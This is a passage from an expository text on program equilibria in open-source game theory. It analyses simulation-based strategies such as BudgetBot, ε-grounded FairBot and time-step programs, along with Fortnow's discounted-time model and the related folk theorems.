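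An evaluator, which runs any member of the class from its text, can exist outside the class. If an algorithm can list all the members, a more powerful program can take a member's text, find it on the list and run it, and the run will halt because every member halts. A new strategy can use this evaluator to run each member on the member's own text and then choose the opposite action. This strategy halts on the text of every member and differs from each of them, so no class that an algorithm can list contains every always-halting strategy. For automata, the outside evaluator is easy to write, because an ordinary program can follow a state table of any size.

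The argument does not depend on computation, so it also applies to definable contracts. Because they permit negation, no definable contract can evaluate all definable contracts, for essentially the same reason that Tarski gave for why arithmetic cannot define its own truth. The argument also assumes that every encounter has a coherent outcome. The strategies of van der Hoek and colleagues can refer directly to the opponent's action and negate the condition because this assumption is dropped, and some encounters between them have no coherent outcome.

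### Enforcing the restriction

A referee has to reject programs outside the class, which is easy if the rule concerns how programs are written. The referee can check a text against Tennenholtz's grammar, or check that an automaton's table has an entry for every state and input, without predicting what the program will do. It is also easy to check the form of a tree in the strategies of van der Hoek and colleagues, but the referee must then find a coherent outcome and select one if there are several.

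Kalai and colleagues suggest that a newspaper or legal body could refuse advertisements that fail to determine a price. They leave open whether an outside designer supplies the devices or the players develop the devices and a vocabulary for describing them.

If the referee lets in programs from outside the class, an equilibrium may fail. Consider a game that admits only the one-line programs `return C` and `return D` and the following program:

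```
def Reader(opponent):
    if opponent == "return D":
        return D
    return C
```

Within this class, Reader correctly predicts whether its opponent will cooperate with it. Two Readers earn 2 each. A player who switches to `return D` gets 0, and one who switches to `return C` still gets 2, so the pair is an equilibrium. If the rules also allow comments, a player can earn 3 by submitting `return D # hello`, because Reader cooperates with that program.

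Modal agents are a restricted class of programs whose conditions are statements about provability. Results about them also do not automatically carry over to opponents outside the class. Two CliqueBots, however, remain an equilibrium no matter which programs the rules later allow.

The table also does not include the existing devices' responses to a new commitment device. If a new kind of lawyer enters the market, someone has to decide how flexible lawyers will treat it. If they cooperate with it and it defects against them, a side that hires it against a flexible lawyer earns 3 instead of 2, so both sides hiring flexible lawyers is no longer an equilibrium.

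## Running the opponent's program with a step limit

Players who do not want to restrict the language can let their programs run each other. A program that runs its opponent does not have to analyse the opponent's text, and, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it treats two opponents alike if they act the same. The shortest FairBot of this kind is the copier described earlier:

```
def SimulatingFairBot(opponent):
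    return run(opponent, my_text)
```

SimulatingFairBot cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against DefectBot and CliqueBot. When two copies, A and B, play each other, however, every run starts another:

```
A runs B on A's text
    B runs A on B's text
        A runs B on A's text
            and so on
```

Each run in this chain can output an action only after the run inside it does, and the chain has no end. Duclaux and colleagues cite this recursion as their reason for focusing on programs that search for proofs.

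Comparing texts first helps only when the two programs are exact copies. Suppose a program cooperates if its opponent's text matches its own and otherwise runs the opponent. If two players submit versions of it that differ by one renamed variable, each version runs the other and neither halts.

### A limit and a default action

The obvious fix is to limit how long the simulation runs. The forum post *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent's program for one second and defects if that program has not returned an action by then. The version below counts steps instead, so its behaviour does not depend on the speed of the computer. The function `run_for(n, p, x)` runs p on x for at most n steps and returns either p's action or `unfinished`.

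```
def BudgetBot(opponent):
    result = run_for(n, opponent, my_text)
    if result == unfinished:
        return D
    return result
```

BudgetBot always halts. It is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only after the opponent has output C when run on BudgetBot's own text, and a deterministic opponent will output C again in the match. However, BudgetBot defects against any cooperator that needs more than n steps.

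BudgetBot does not cooperate with its own copy. Suppose it takes T steps against the copy. The simulated copy also needs T steps, since it is the same program with the same input. A step-by-step interpreter spends at least one step on each step it simulates, so if the simulation finished, BudgetBot would need at least T steps to run it and at least one more to output the action. That makes at least T + 1 steps, which contradicts the assumption that it takes T. The simulation therefore never finishes, however large n is, so both copies defect by default and both players get 0.

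Two BudgetBots are not an equilibrium either. If n is large enough to run CooperateBot, a player who switches to CooperateBot gets 2 instead of 0. BudgetBot can be half of a cooperative equilibrium, though, if the other half does not simulate:

```
def Partner(opponent):
    if opponent == text_of_BudgetBot:
        return C
    return D
```

If n steps are enough for this comparison, BudgetBot finds that Partner cooperates, and each player earns 2. A player who replaces BudgetBot faces defection and earns at most 0. A player who replaces Partner can earn at most 2, because BudgetBot is unexploitable. Partner's author has to know BudgetBot's exact text, but BudgetBot's author doesn't need to know anything about Partner.

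### The idling defector

Changing the default action from D to C gives a program that cooperates with its copies. Call it LenientBot. Two LenientBots each run out of steps, cooperate and earn 2. But the other player could submit this instead:

```
def Idler(opponent):
    count to n + 1
    return D
```

LenientBot cooperates because its simulation reaches the step limit before Idler outputs anything. Idler's player gets 3 and LenientBot's player gets −1, so two LenientBots are not an equilibrium. A larger n does not help, because for every n there is an Idler that counts further. An overall time limit for all programs does not help either, because a program that uses nearly all of its allowed time before defecting leaves its opponent no time to simulate it to the end.

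### Unequal limits

Suppose that program 1 has limit n, program 2 has a larger limit m, and each has its own default. A program that finishes simulating another takes more steps than the program it simulates, so at most one of the two simulations can finish. If program 1's simulation finished, program 2's would not, and program 2 would run for at least m steps. But program 1 can simulate only n steps, which is fewer than m, so its simulation cannot finish and it plays its default. Program 2 copies that default if program 1's whole run fits within m steps, and otherwise plays its own.

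For example, let simulating one step cost ten steps, let everything else in a program take 50, and let program 1 have a limit of 1,000. Program 1 then takes 10,050 steps. A limit of 5,000 is too short for program 2 to see the result, and a limit of 20,000 is long enough. The outcomes list program 1's action first:

| Program 1's default | Program 2's default | Program 2's limit is 5,000 | Program 2's limit is 20,000 |
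|---|---|---|---|
| **D** | **D** | D, D | D, D |
| **C** | **C** | C, C | C, C |
| **C** | **D** | C, D | C, C |
| **D** | **C** | D, C | D, D |

With the long limit, the default of the program that reaches its step limit first determines both actions. A LenientBot with a limit of 1,000 and a BudgetBot with a limit of 20,000 therefore cooperate. They are still not an equilibrium, because BudgetBot's player could submit Idler instead and get 3.

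### Passing on an allowance

A comment on the BudgetBot post suggests giving each program a fixed allowance of steps, part of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. The allowance then becomes a second input. One program of this kind is:

```
def AllowanceBot(opponent, allowance):
    if allowance < 1000:
        return C
    result = run(opponent, my_text, allowance / 20)
    if result == C:
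        return C
    return D
```

If two copies of AllowanceBot start with 1,000,000 steps each, the first runs the second with 50,000 steps, the simulated second runs the first with 2,500, and that simulated first runs the second with 125. The innermost copy cooperates without running its opponent, each of the others cooperates because its simulated opponent did, and both players earn 2. Idler now gains nothing, because AllowanceBot defects if a simulated opponent uses up its allowance without returning a move.

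AllowanceBot can finish simulating its copy because the simulated copy has a smaller allowance than the real one. But this difference also means that the simulation doesn't necessarily show what the opponent will do in the match. A program that defects when its allowance is exactly 1,000,000 and cooperates otherwise will pass the test and then defect in the match, earning a payoff of 3. It can tell from its allowance whether a run is real. Programs that decide at random when to stop simulating avoid revealing this.

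### Charging for computation time

Another approach is to let programs run as long as they like but lower their payoff the longer they run. In his 2008 blog post *Discounted Time*, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow observes that a one-hour limit makes us happy with a solution that takes an hour and unhappy with one that takes 61 minutes. Economists multiply a payoff by a factor slightly below 1 for every period of waiting, and Fortnow does the same for every step of computation.

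Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, applies this idea to program games. If player i's program halts after tᵢ steps, player i receives

δ^tᵢ × uᵢ(a₁, a₂),

where δ is a number just below 1. With δ = 1 − 10⁻¹², a billion steps cost about 0.1% of the payoff and a trillion steps cost about 63%. A player whose program never halts gets zero. If the other program does halt, its player gets the best discounted payoff that its action could have earned, so that nobody suffers because an opponent runs forever. All payoffs must be zero or more, since discounting a loss would reward the player for delaying it. Fortnow's Prisoner's Dilemma adds 1 to each of the standard payoffs, so mutual cooperation pays 3 and mutual defection pays 1.

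Discounting payoffs for running time does not turn two LenientBots into an equilibrium. Idler would earn almost 4 × δⁿ, which falls below 3 only if n is at least about 288 billion steps. But two LenientBots with that limit would simulate each other for at least that many steps, so each would earn less than 2.25, and either could earn almost 3 by switching to CooperateBot.

Fortnow's equilibrium programs therefore compare texts first and simulate only deviators:

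```
def TimedProgram(opponent):
    if opponent matches the agreed text:
        return agreed action
    action = run(opponent, my_text)
    return the reply to action that is worst for the opponent
```

The simulation has no step limit. If a deviator idles and then defects, TimedProgram waits and then defects too, so the deviator gets at most 1. If the deviator never halts, neither does TimedProgram, and the deviator gets 0. TimedProgram therefore does not need to determine whether its opponent will halt.

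TimedProgram computes a deviator's action before choosing its own, so it can punish more severely than Tennenholtz's program. In matching pennies, where the winner gets 2 and the loser gets 0, a deviator in Tennenholtz's theorem can still toss a coin and expect 1. Fortnow lets players choose their programs at random but requires the programs themselves to be deterministic, so TimedProgram can run the deviator's program, determine which side it will show, and win every time. An agreement under which player 1 wins only a quarter of the matches, and so expects 0.5, can therefore be an equilibrium in Fortnow's theorem but not in Tennenholtz's.

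Fortnow's folk theorem covers every agreement that gives each player at least as much as this punishment would, including agreements that need shared randomness. For any margin of error, some δ close enough to 1 gives an equilibrium with payoffs within that margin of the agreed ones. The players share randomness much as in the contracts of Kalai and colleagues, except that each writes a random string of bits into their program instead of submitting a sealed number.

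The theorem also requires that each player could earn more than the punishment leaves them. Fortnow shows why with this game:

| | Player 2 plays left | Player 2 plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays up** | 1, 5 | 1, 4 |
| **Player 1 plays down** | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the players agree to play (up, left) half the time and (down, right) the other half, which gives them 1 and 3 on average. Player 1 gets 1 from playing up whatever player 2 does, so player 2 cannot punish player 1 for playing up instead of following the agreement. A program that plays up at once also saves the time needed to compare texts. If player 1 uses that program, player 2 prefers left and gets 5. The agreement therefore fails for every δ below 1, however little time the comparison takes.

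Simulation without a step limit produces an equilibrium in a game that otherwise has none. Two players each name a whole number. The larger number wins 100, the smaller wins nothing, and equal numbers win 50 each. In the ordinary game, each player can always gain by naming a large enough number. In Fortnow's version, both programs output 1 if their texts match; otherwise each runs its opponent and adds 1 to the opponent's number. Any other program loses to this one or runs forever, so neither player gains by switching, and both earn almost 50. If the simulation had a step limit, a different program could wait until the limit had passed and then output a larger number.

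The regress can still occur if the players fail to coordinate on the text. If they submit two versions of TimedProgram that differ by a renamed variable, each version treats the other as a deviator and runs it. Neither program halts, so both players get 0, which is less than the 1 they would get from mutual defection.

### Paying to simulate the other player

The regress cannot start if only one side simulates. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which player 1 may give up a fixed amount of payoff to learn player 2's action by simulation before choosing their own. Player 2 does not know whether player 1 has done so. The simulation is always accurate, and player 1 always plays a best reply to the action it reveals.

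In their example, Alice is considering whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage her savings of $100,000. If Bobble has told the assistant to cooperate, it makes a profit of $50,000, which the two sides split. If Bobble has told it to defect, Bobble takes the savings and the profit. Alice can also walk away, or pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate the assistant and then trust it only if it cooperates. In thousands of dollars, with Alice's payoff first:

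| | Bobble cooperates | Bobble defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice trusts** | 25, 25 | −100, 150 |
| **Alice walks away** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Alice simulates** | 18, 25 | −7, 0 |

Without the last row, Bobble defects with high probability in every equilibrium and Alice walks away. Simulation adds an equilibrium in which they usually do business. If Bobble defects with probability p, Alice expects 25 − 125p thousand dollars from trusting and 18 − 25p from simulating, which are equal when p = 7/100. If Alice simulates with probability s, Bobble expects 25 from cooperating and 150 × (1 − s) from defecting, which are equal when s = 5/6. Alice therefore simulates five times out of six and otherwise trusts Bobble without simulating. On average, she gains $16,250 and Bobble gains $25,000.

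Halving the cost to $3,500 would halve Bobble's defection rate to 3.5%, but Alice would still simulate five times out of six, because that frequency depends only on Bobble's payoffs. The bad equilibrium would also remain. At the original cost of $7,000, simulating is not worthwhile if Bobble defects with a probability of at least 72%, and Alice's best choice is to walk away.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that letting player 1 simulate player 2 creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if distrust of player 2 is the only obstacle to cooperation and simulating reduces player 1's payoff by a small enough amount. More precisely, both players must do better when player 2 can make a binding commitment than in any equilibrium of the original game, and the payoffs must not have certain ties.

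The Prisoner's Dilemma does not satisfy this condition. A simulator who plays a best reply defects against a cooperator, so player 2 gains nothing by being predictable and also defects. BudgetBot supports cooperation with Partner because its player has committed to returning the opponent's cooperation. Alice has made no such commitment, but it is in her interest to trust an honest assistant.

Simulation can also do harm. Suppose player 1 proposes a joint business that would earn both players 100, and player 2 would keep the profit in an account with a secret password. Without simulation, guessing the password is too risky for player 1, so the business goes ahead. If player 1 can easily simulate player 2, it could learn the password and take the money, so player 2 refuses the proposal and neither player earns the profit.

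### What test runs establish

If a program runs its opponent on the program's own text and the run finishes, the output is the opponent's move in the match. When two copies of a simulating program play each other, neither can complete this run, so a programmer might test the opponent on an easier input instead. The BudgetBot post discusses a program that cooperates with any opponent that cooperates with CooperateBot. An opponent can pass this test and still defect in the match by cooperating only when it receives CooperateBot's text.

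The post's version of this opponent runs the program it faces without giving it an opponent's text to read, so it does not need to recognise CooperateBot's text. CooperateBot ignores its input and still returns C, which the opponent copies. The testing program needs an opponent to test, so it stops with an error, and the opponent defects. Adding test inputs would only lengthen the list of texts on which the opponent has to behave well. The earlier theorem on finitely many responses showed that a broad class of strategies must rely on such a list.

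*A failed solution to open-source game theory* also tries editing the opponent's code. Its program, an inspector, finds every instruction in the opponent's code that would run the inspector on the opponent's own text. It replaces each one with the answer C, and cooperates if the edited program can no longer defect. The inspector cooperates with BudgetBot because the edit removes the slow simulation. In the actual match, BudgetBot still has to simulate the inspector, and if it runs out of time, it defects while the inspector cooperates. Two inspectors also fail to cooperate with each other, because neither contains an instruction that the other would replace.

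### Deviations that the opponent cannot observe

Duclaux and colleagues prove a general theorem about players who have only partial information about each other's programs. In their model, a program receives a belief instead of the opponent's text. The belief is a probability distribution over the finite set of programs the opponent could have submitted, and the rules specify which belief each program produces. If the belief always assigns probability 1 to the true program, the model is the usual program game. If all programs produce the same belief, players learn nothing.

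A player has undetectable deviations if they can always change their program's action without changing what the opponent's program observes. Formally, for any program p the player might submit, any belief μ the player's program might receive, and any action x, there is a program that produces the same belief about the player as p and plays x when it receives μ.

The theorem is that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. ("Pure" means that nobody randomises.) Suppose that two programs in equilibrium play a and b, and that player 1 would do better with x against b. Player 1 can then switch to a program that plays x and looks the same to player 2's program. Player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays b and player 1 gains, which contradicts equilibrium. So a is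 a best reply to b, and by the same argument b is a best reply to a. Conversely, programs that ignore their input and play a pure Nash equilibrium are always in equilibrium.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this leaves only mutual defection. Suppose each program receives only the results of the other's tests against CooperateBot and DefectBot. If programs can distinguish these tests from the match, then for every pattern of test results, some program produces that pattern and defects in the match. Duclaux and colleagues conclude that testing can deter a player only if the inputs in the match are indistinguishable from the test inputs. BudgetBot meets this requirement when its simulation finishes, because it runs the opponent on the same text the opponent receives in the match.

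Duclaux and colleagues also derive a quick way to rule out undetectable deviations. A player can have them only if each observation the opponent can make could be produced by at least one program for each action. With 1,000 admissible programs and two actions, this allows at most 500 different observations. Under full transparency, every program produces a different observation, so neither player has undetectable deviations. Having few observations does not guarantee them, however. If programs learn only whether the opponent will cooperate in the match, there are just two observations, but a player cannot switch from cooperation to defection unnoticed.

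In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players defect in every pure equilibrium if at least one of them has undetectable deviations. That player defects by the argument above. The other player would then get −1 by cooperating but can get 0 by playing DefectBot, so it defects too.

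## Running the opponent's program with a random stopping rule

AllowanceBot failed because a program could detect from its allowance whether it was in a simulation or in the match. A program can avoid this problem by choosing at random whether to simulate its opponent. Every simulated run then receives the same input as the real one, and a chain of simulations still ends.

### The ε-grounded FairBot

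Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed this program, in which ε is a small probability:

```
def GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return C
    return run(opponent, my_text)
```

Without the clause about ε, this program is SimulatingFairBot, whose copies run each other forever. Suppose ε is 0.05 and two copies, A and B, play each other. A cooperates outright with probability 5% and otherwise runs B. The simulated B also cooperates outright with probability 5% and otherwise runs A, and so on. The chain of simulations is still going after n runs with probability 0.95ⁿ, which is about 0.6% for n = 100 and approaches zero as n grows, so the two copies halt with probability one.

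The last run in the chain outputs C, and every run before it copies that action. Two copies therefore always cooperate, and each player earns 2.

The average number of runs in a chain is

1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + … = 1/ε,

which is 20 when ε is 0.05. This includes the run that takes place in the match itself, so the average number of simulations is 19. Each player's program starts its own chain, so a match between two copies takes 40 runs on average.

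### The opponent's best response

Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability x when it receives the text of the ε-grounded FairBot. The ε-grounded FairBot then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)x. At the standard payoffs, the opponent's player gains 3 whenever the ε-grounded FairBot cooperates and pays 1 whenever the opponent does, so the player's expected payoff is

3(ε + (1 − ε)x) − x = 3ε + (2 − 3ε)x.

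If ε is below 2/3, the opponent's expected payoff increases with x, its probability of cooperating, so its best response is to always cooperate, which earns 2. With ε = 0.05, an opponent that always defects earns only 0.15, and one that cooperates half the time earns 1.075. If ε is exactly 2/3, every opponent earns 2. Above 2/3, the program cooperates outright so often that defection earns more.

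The calculation applies to every opponent that halts. Idler, which defects after LenientBot's step limit has passed, earns 0.15 here because the simulation has no step limit.

The players do not have to agree on the program's exact text or even on ε. In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Oesterheld (2022) states that two ε-grounded FairBots with different values of ε form an equilibrium if neither value exceeds 2/3 and at least one is above zero. One of the programs can therefore be SimulatingFairBot, which is an ε-grounded FairBot with ε = 0.

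The ε-grounded FairBot is slightly exploitable because it sometimes cooperates outright, even with defectors. Against DefectBot, its player loses ε on average. Reducing ε to 0.001 reduces this loss to 0.001 but lengthens the average chain to 1,000 runs. In *49*, a podcast interview with Oesterheld, Filan (2026) objects that these repeated runs are wasteful. Oesterheld replies that an interpreter could recognise the pattern and draw the length of the chain at random, without carrying out each run.

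### Same behaviour, same treatment

The ε-grounded FairBot uses only one fact about its opponent, the action that the opponent outputs on one text. It therefore treats behaviourally equivalent opponents alike without deciding whether any two programs are equivalent. It also treats many non-equivalent programs alike, since their actions on other texts do not matter.

Like Tester, the ε-grounded FairBot is not subject to the limit that Rice's theorem sets on always-halting programs, because it does not always halt. Given the text of LOOP, it cooperates immediately with probability ε and otherwise runs forever.

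The program also cooperates with CooperateBot, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Filan finds this "pretty sad". Oesterheld answers that a strategic player might have a reason to submit CooperateBot. Suppose player 2 chooses at random from a list of programs in which program 0 is CooperateBot and each later program cooperates exactly when its opponent cooperates with the program before it. If player 2 picks program k with probability ε(1 − ε)ᵏ and ε is 0.05, player 2 submits CooperateBot 5% of the time and program 1 4.75% of the time. An opponent that defects only against CooperateBot gains 1 when it meets CooperateBot but loses 3 when it meets program 1, so it does worse on average than an opponent that always cooperates.

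This defence depends on who wrote the opponent. Oesterheld agrees that defecting makes sense against a CooperateBot that nobody designed strategically. But the program would have to find out whether the opponent would still cooperate if the program defected, and it cannot learn this from a single run of the opponent on the program's actual text.

### A repeated game inside a single match

Oesterheld compares the ε-grounded FairBot to tit-for-tat. Outright cooperation corresponds to tit-for-tat's first round, and the simulated action corresponds to the opponent's previous move.

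The payoffs also match once the repeated game's totals are multiplied by ε. A repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that ends after each round with probability ε = 0.05 lasts 20 rounds on average. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always defects earns 3 in the first round and nothing afterwards, while a player who always cooperates earns 2 per round, for an average total of 40. Multiplying these totals by ε gives 0.15 and 2, the payoffs in the program game.

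The same construction turns any repeated-game strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last action into a program for a two-player game. With probability ε, the program plays the strategy's opening move. Otherwise, it runs the opponent's program and responds to the resulting action as the strategy would. Oesterheld proves that these programs inherit properties of the original strategies, such as how much an opponent can gain by exploiting them.

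Many well-known strategies need more information than that. Grim trigger, which defects forever once the opponent has defected, depends on the whole history. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its own last action if the opponent cooperated and switches if the opponent defected, so it needs both players' last actions. Starting several simulations to gather this information would bring back the endless regress.

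### Why the method fails with three players

The obvious extension to three players is to run both opponents with probability 1 − ε. If all three programs do this, each run starts 2(1 − ε) further runs on average, or 1.9 when ε is 0.05. Those runs start an average of 3.61 more, and the expected number keeps growing with each level.

The programs may never halt at all. If f is the probability that a run halts, then

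f = ε + (1 − ε)f²,

because the run either stops at once or needs both of its simulations to halt. The equation has two solutions, f = 1 and f = ε/(1 − ε). Cooper and colleagues show that the halting probability is at most ε/(1 − ε) when ε is below ½. At ε = 0.05, a run therefore halts only about 5% of the time. They also prove a general limit: if each run starts more than one further run on average, the probability of halting is below one.

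The same thing can happen with two players. If an opponent runs the ε-grounded FairBot twice to estimate how often it cooperates, each run leads to two more with probability 1 − ε, and the same equation applies.

In some games, each program can simulate just one other player, chosen at random. Cooper and colleagues describe a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma in which each cooperator gives 1 to every player, including itself, and each defector keeps 2 for itself. Suppose each program cooperates without simulating anyone with probability ε, and otherwise copies the player it simulates. A player who switches to always defecting gains 1, but each of the others then defects with probability (1 − ε)/(1 + ε). At ε = 0.05 this is about 90%, which lowers the defector's expected payoff by 1.81. Cooperation is an equilibrium whenever ε is at most 1/3.

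This works because the others can punish a defector by defecting themselves, without knowing who defected first. It fails in the game described earlier, where player 1 can punish a culprit only by transferring 3 from player 2 to player 3, or the reverse. If player 1's program runs player 2's and the result is a defection, player 2 may be the culprit or may be punishing player 3. Cooper and colleagues check the possible ways of choosing whom to simulate and find that none supports full cooperation.

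### Choosing a time step first

Cooper and colleagues solve the problem by having each program choose its place in the imagined repeated game before simulating anyone. All the programs receive the same endless sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. In outline, each program works like this:

```
def TimeStepBot(programs, shared):
    T = how many numbers come before the first one below ε
    history = []
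    for k = T, T-1, ..., 1:
        rest = shared without its first k numbers
        run every program on rest
        add their actions to history
    return policy(history)
```

The number T is the program's time step. If T is 0, the program plays its opening move without simulating anyone. Otherwise it runs all the programs, including its own, on shortened copies of the sequence, and its policy chooses an action based on the resulting history.

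Suppose that ε is 0.05 and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. The first number below ε comes after three others, so T is 3:

| Numbers removed | Rest of the sequence begins | Time step of the programs | What they respond to |
|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | 0.02 | 0 | nothing |
| **2** | 0.88, 0.02 | 1 | one round |
| **1** | 0.31, 0.88, 0.02 | 2 | two rounds |
| **None (the match)** | 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02 | 3 | three rounds |

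Every simulation runs at an earlier time step than the program that started it, so no chain of simulations is longer than T. Since T is finite with probability one, the programs halt with probability one for any number of players. They also halt if they use different values of ε.

A program also cannot identify a simulation by its random numbers, because removing numbers from the front of a random sequence leaves another random sequence. Similarly, players in a repeated game that ends at random do not know which round is the last.

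A program that halts with probability one can still take unreasonably long to run. With three players and a common ε, a program at time step T starts a tree of 4ᵀ − 1 simulations, because each simulated program repeats all the earlier rounds. At T = 10, that is over a million simulations. Large values of T are rare, but the tree grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the expected running time is infinite for small ε.

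Most of these simulations are duplicates, however. Each earlier time step has only three different runs, one for each program, so time step 10 needs only 30 runs. Cooper and colleagues therefore use memoisation, storing the result of each run and looking it up when the same run is needed again. At ε = 0.05, this leaves an average of 57 different simulations. They prove that memoisation makes the expected running time finite, and polynomial in 1/ε if the policies run in polynomial time.

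### A folk theorem with shared random numbers

Because these programs have access to a whole history, they can carry out strategies such as grim trigger. Cooper and colleagues use this to prove a folk theorem for any number of players. If the players could reach certain payoffs with shared randomisation, and those payoffs give each player strictly more than the others can hold that player to, then for a small enough ε some equilibrium of these programs produces them.

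In this construction, the players agree on a joint action for each time step so that the average over all time steps gives the agreed payoffs. If a player departs from the plan, the others punish that player at every later time step. When ε is small, most matches take place at a late time step, so a deviator gains little from the early time steps before the others detect the deviation.

In the Battle of the Sexes, for example, both programs can play a at even time steps and b at odd ones. They always choose the same action because they share a time step. With ε = 0.05, the time step is even about 51.3% of the time, so the players' expected payoffs are 1.51 and 1.49. A slightly different sequence would give each player exactly 1.5, a pair of payoffs that Tennenholtz's theorem does not cover.

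Cooper and colleagues suggest that the players could supply the shared numbers by writing random bit strings into their programs, as in Fortnow's theorem, which the programs would then combine to generate one sequence. But strings of finite length allow only finitely many sequences, so there is a latest possible time step. A program that detected this time step could rule out being in a simulation and safely defect. Cooper and colleagues hope that long strings would make this impractical to exploit, but leave the question for future work.

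### Checking for private randomness

Programs in this setting also receive private random numbers, which the other players' programs do not see. A program that uses these numbers to choose its action is hard to simulate correctly, because the simulating program can only substitute other numbers. If it uses the same substitutes in several simulations, the simulated actions can become correlated even though they would be independent in the match.

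Cooper and colleagues therefore want a simulation to return a special marker, instead of an action, whenever the action depends on private numbers. The policy can then treat the marker as a deviation and punish it. But Rice's theorem makes it undecidable whether a program's output depends on its private numbers. This program shows why:

```
def Gambler(programs, shared, private):
    n = a whole number drawn at random, using private
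    if M halts within n steps:
        return D
    return C
```

Here M is any program without input, and n can be arbitrarily large. If M never halts, Gambler cooperates whatever its private numbers are. If M halts, Gambler's action depends on whether n is large enough. A general test for whether a program's action depends on its private numbers would therefore decide whether M halts.

Cooper and colleagues instead check whether the program reads its private numbers during the run. An interpreter can do this by tracking which parts of memory the program uses. Passing the private numbers on to another simulated program does not count as reading them.

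This test catches every program whose action depends on private numbers, since such a program has to read them. But it also catches programs that read the numbers without their action depending on them. If M never halts, Gambler always cooperates, just as CooperateBot does, but a simulation of Gambler returns the marker and a simulation of CooperateBot returns C. The programs that use this test can therefore treat two opponents differently even though both opponents always take the same action.

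### Three pirates with separate random numbers

If the programs have no shared random numbers, each determines its time step from its own random sequence and simulates the other programs on shortened copies of that sequence. Different players' programs can then be at different time steps, so they may not all detect a deviation together.

Cooper and colleagues illustrate the problem with three pirates who have 30 gold pieces to divide. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer. If all cooperate, each gets 10. If anyone defects, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing. The exception is that if two pirates hire lawyers, all three get 9, whatever the third pirate does. A single lawyer costs the pirate who hired it 1 if nobody defects, and has no effect if somebody does. Pirate 1 therefore gets:

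| Pirate 1's action | Others both cooperate | Only one hires a lawyer; the other cooperates | Others both hire lawyers | Others both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| **Defect** | 14 | 14 | 9 | 14 |
| **Hire a lawyer** | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 |

Any two pirates can limit the third's payoff to 9 by hiring lawyers. Full cooperation gives each pirate 10, so it can be an equilibrium under both Tennenholtz's theorem and the folk theorem with shared random numbers.

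With shared random numbers, the pirates' programs can cooperate until one pirate deviates, after which the other two hire lawyers at every time step. At ε = 0.05, a pirate who always defects gets 14 in the 5% of matches that take place at time step 0, and 9 in all others. That averages 9.25, which is less than 10.

Without shared random numbers, pirate 1 can submit a program that looks at the number immediately after the one that fixed its time step, defects if this number is below ¾, and cooperates otherwise. When another pirate's program simulates pirate 1's at earlier time steps, it removes numbers only from the front of its sequence, so the deciding number stays the same. In each match, pirate 1's program therefore either defects in all of pirate 2's simulations of earlier time steps or cooperates in all of them.

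Pirate 2's and pirate 3's programs each find only cooperation at least a quarter of the time. A program that finds only cooperation must cooperate, because it would find the same thing in the equilibrium. The programs use separate random numbers, so whether one detects defection is independent of whether the other does and of what pirate 1 actually does in the match.

If they punish with lawyers, both hire one in at most 9/16 of matches, and pirate 1 then gets 9. In the remaining 7/16, pirate 1 gets 14 when defecting and 10 when cooperating, which averages 13. Pirate 1's expected payoff is therefore at least

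9/16 × 9 + 7/16 × 13 = 10.75.

If they punish by defecting instead, pirate 1 still gets 14 whenever its own program defects, which alone adds ¾ × 14 = 10.5 to its expected payoff. Cooper and colleagues show that mixing the two punishments does not help either. Pirate 1 gains by deviating whichever punishment they use, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium of these programs.

### A limit on all simulation-based programs

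A cleverer simulation scheme might still have let the pirates cooperate, so Cooper and colleagues also consider a much wider class of programs. They call a program simulationist if it uses the submitted programs only by running them, either on one another or on other simulationist programs. DefectBot is simulationist, and so is any program that tests its opponent against DefectBot. They also exclude programs designed to run forever in response to a bad action.

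The time step of any such program can be defined as the greatest depth of its tree of simulations. If a player's program deviates only at time step t or later, the others can detect the deviation only at time step t + 1 or later.

Suppose simulationist programs kept all three pirates cooperating. Let t be the latest time step that pirate 1's program reaches with probability at least ¾, and let pirate 1 defect from then on. The others cannot deter this by defecting, since pirate 1 would still get at least ¾ × 14 = 10.5. They would have to use lawyers, which work only if both of them detect the defection.

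Let p be the probability that pirate 1 defects, and s the probability that pirate 2's program detects it. Even if pirate 3's program always does, pirate 1 gains 4 by defecting when pirate 2's program misses it, and loses 1 when both hire lawyers. Deterrence therefore requires

4p(1 − s) − s ≤ 0.

Since p is at least ¾, s is also at least ¾, so pirate 2's program reaches time step t + 1 with probability at least ¾. If pirate 2 defects from t + 1 on, the same argument shows that pirate 1's program reaches t + 2 with probability at least ¾. But t was the latest time step for which this was true, which is a contradiction.

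Without shared random numbers, simulation-based programs cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's text-comparing programs can. Two pirates whose programs compare texts always notice a deviator together, which simulation does not guarantee.

### When separate randomness is enough

The pirates have difficulty because one lawyer is useless without another. This kind of dependence does not arise in games with additively separable payoffs, where each player's payoff is a sum of terms, one for each player's action. The Prisoner's Dilemma is one such game, since each player's cooperation lowers that player's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, whatever the other does.

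For these games, Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem that does not require shared random numbers. Their programs can reach any payoffs that independently randomised strategies produce, provided each player gets strictly more than the others can limit that player to.

The theorem covers the three-player game in which player 1 punishes by transferring 3 from one player to another. In the equilibrium, player 1's program punishes whoever defected first, and players 2 and 3 defect once anyone has defected. Player 2 gains 5 by always defecting. Each of the other two players detects this with probability 1 − ε, and each punishment lowers player 2's payoff by another 3. The expected loss is therefore 6(1 − ε), which exceeds the gain when ε is below 1/6.

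### Equilibria still to characterise

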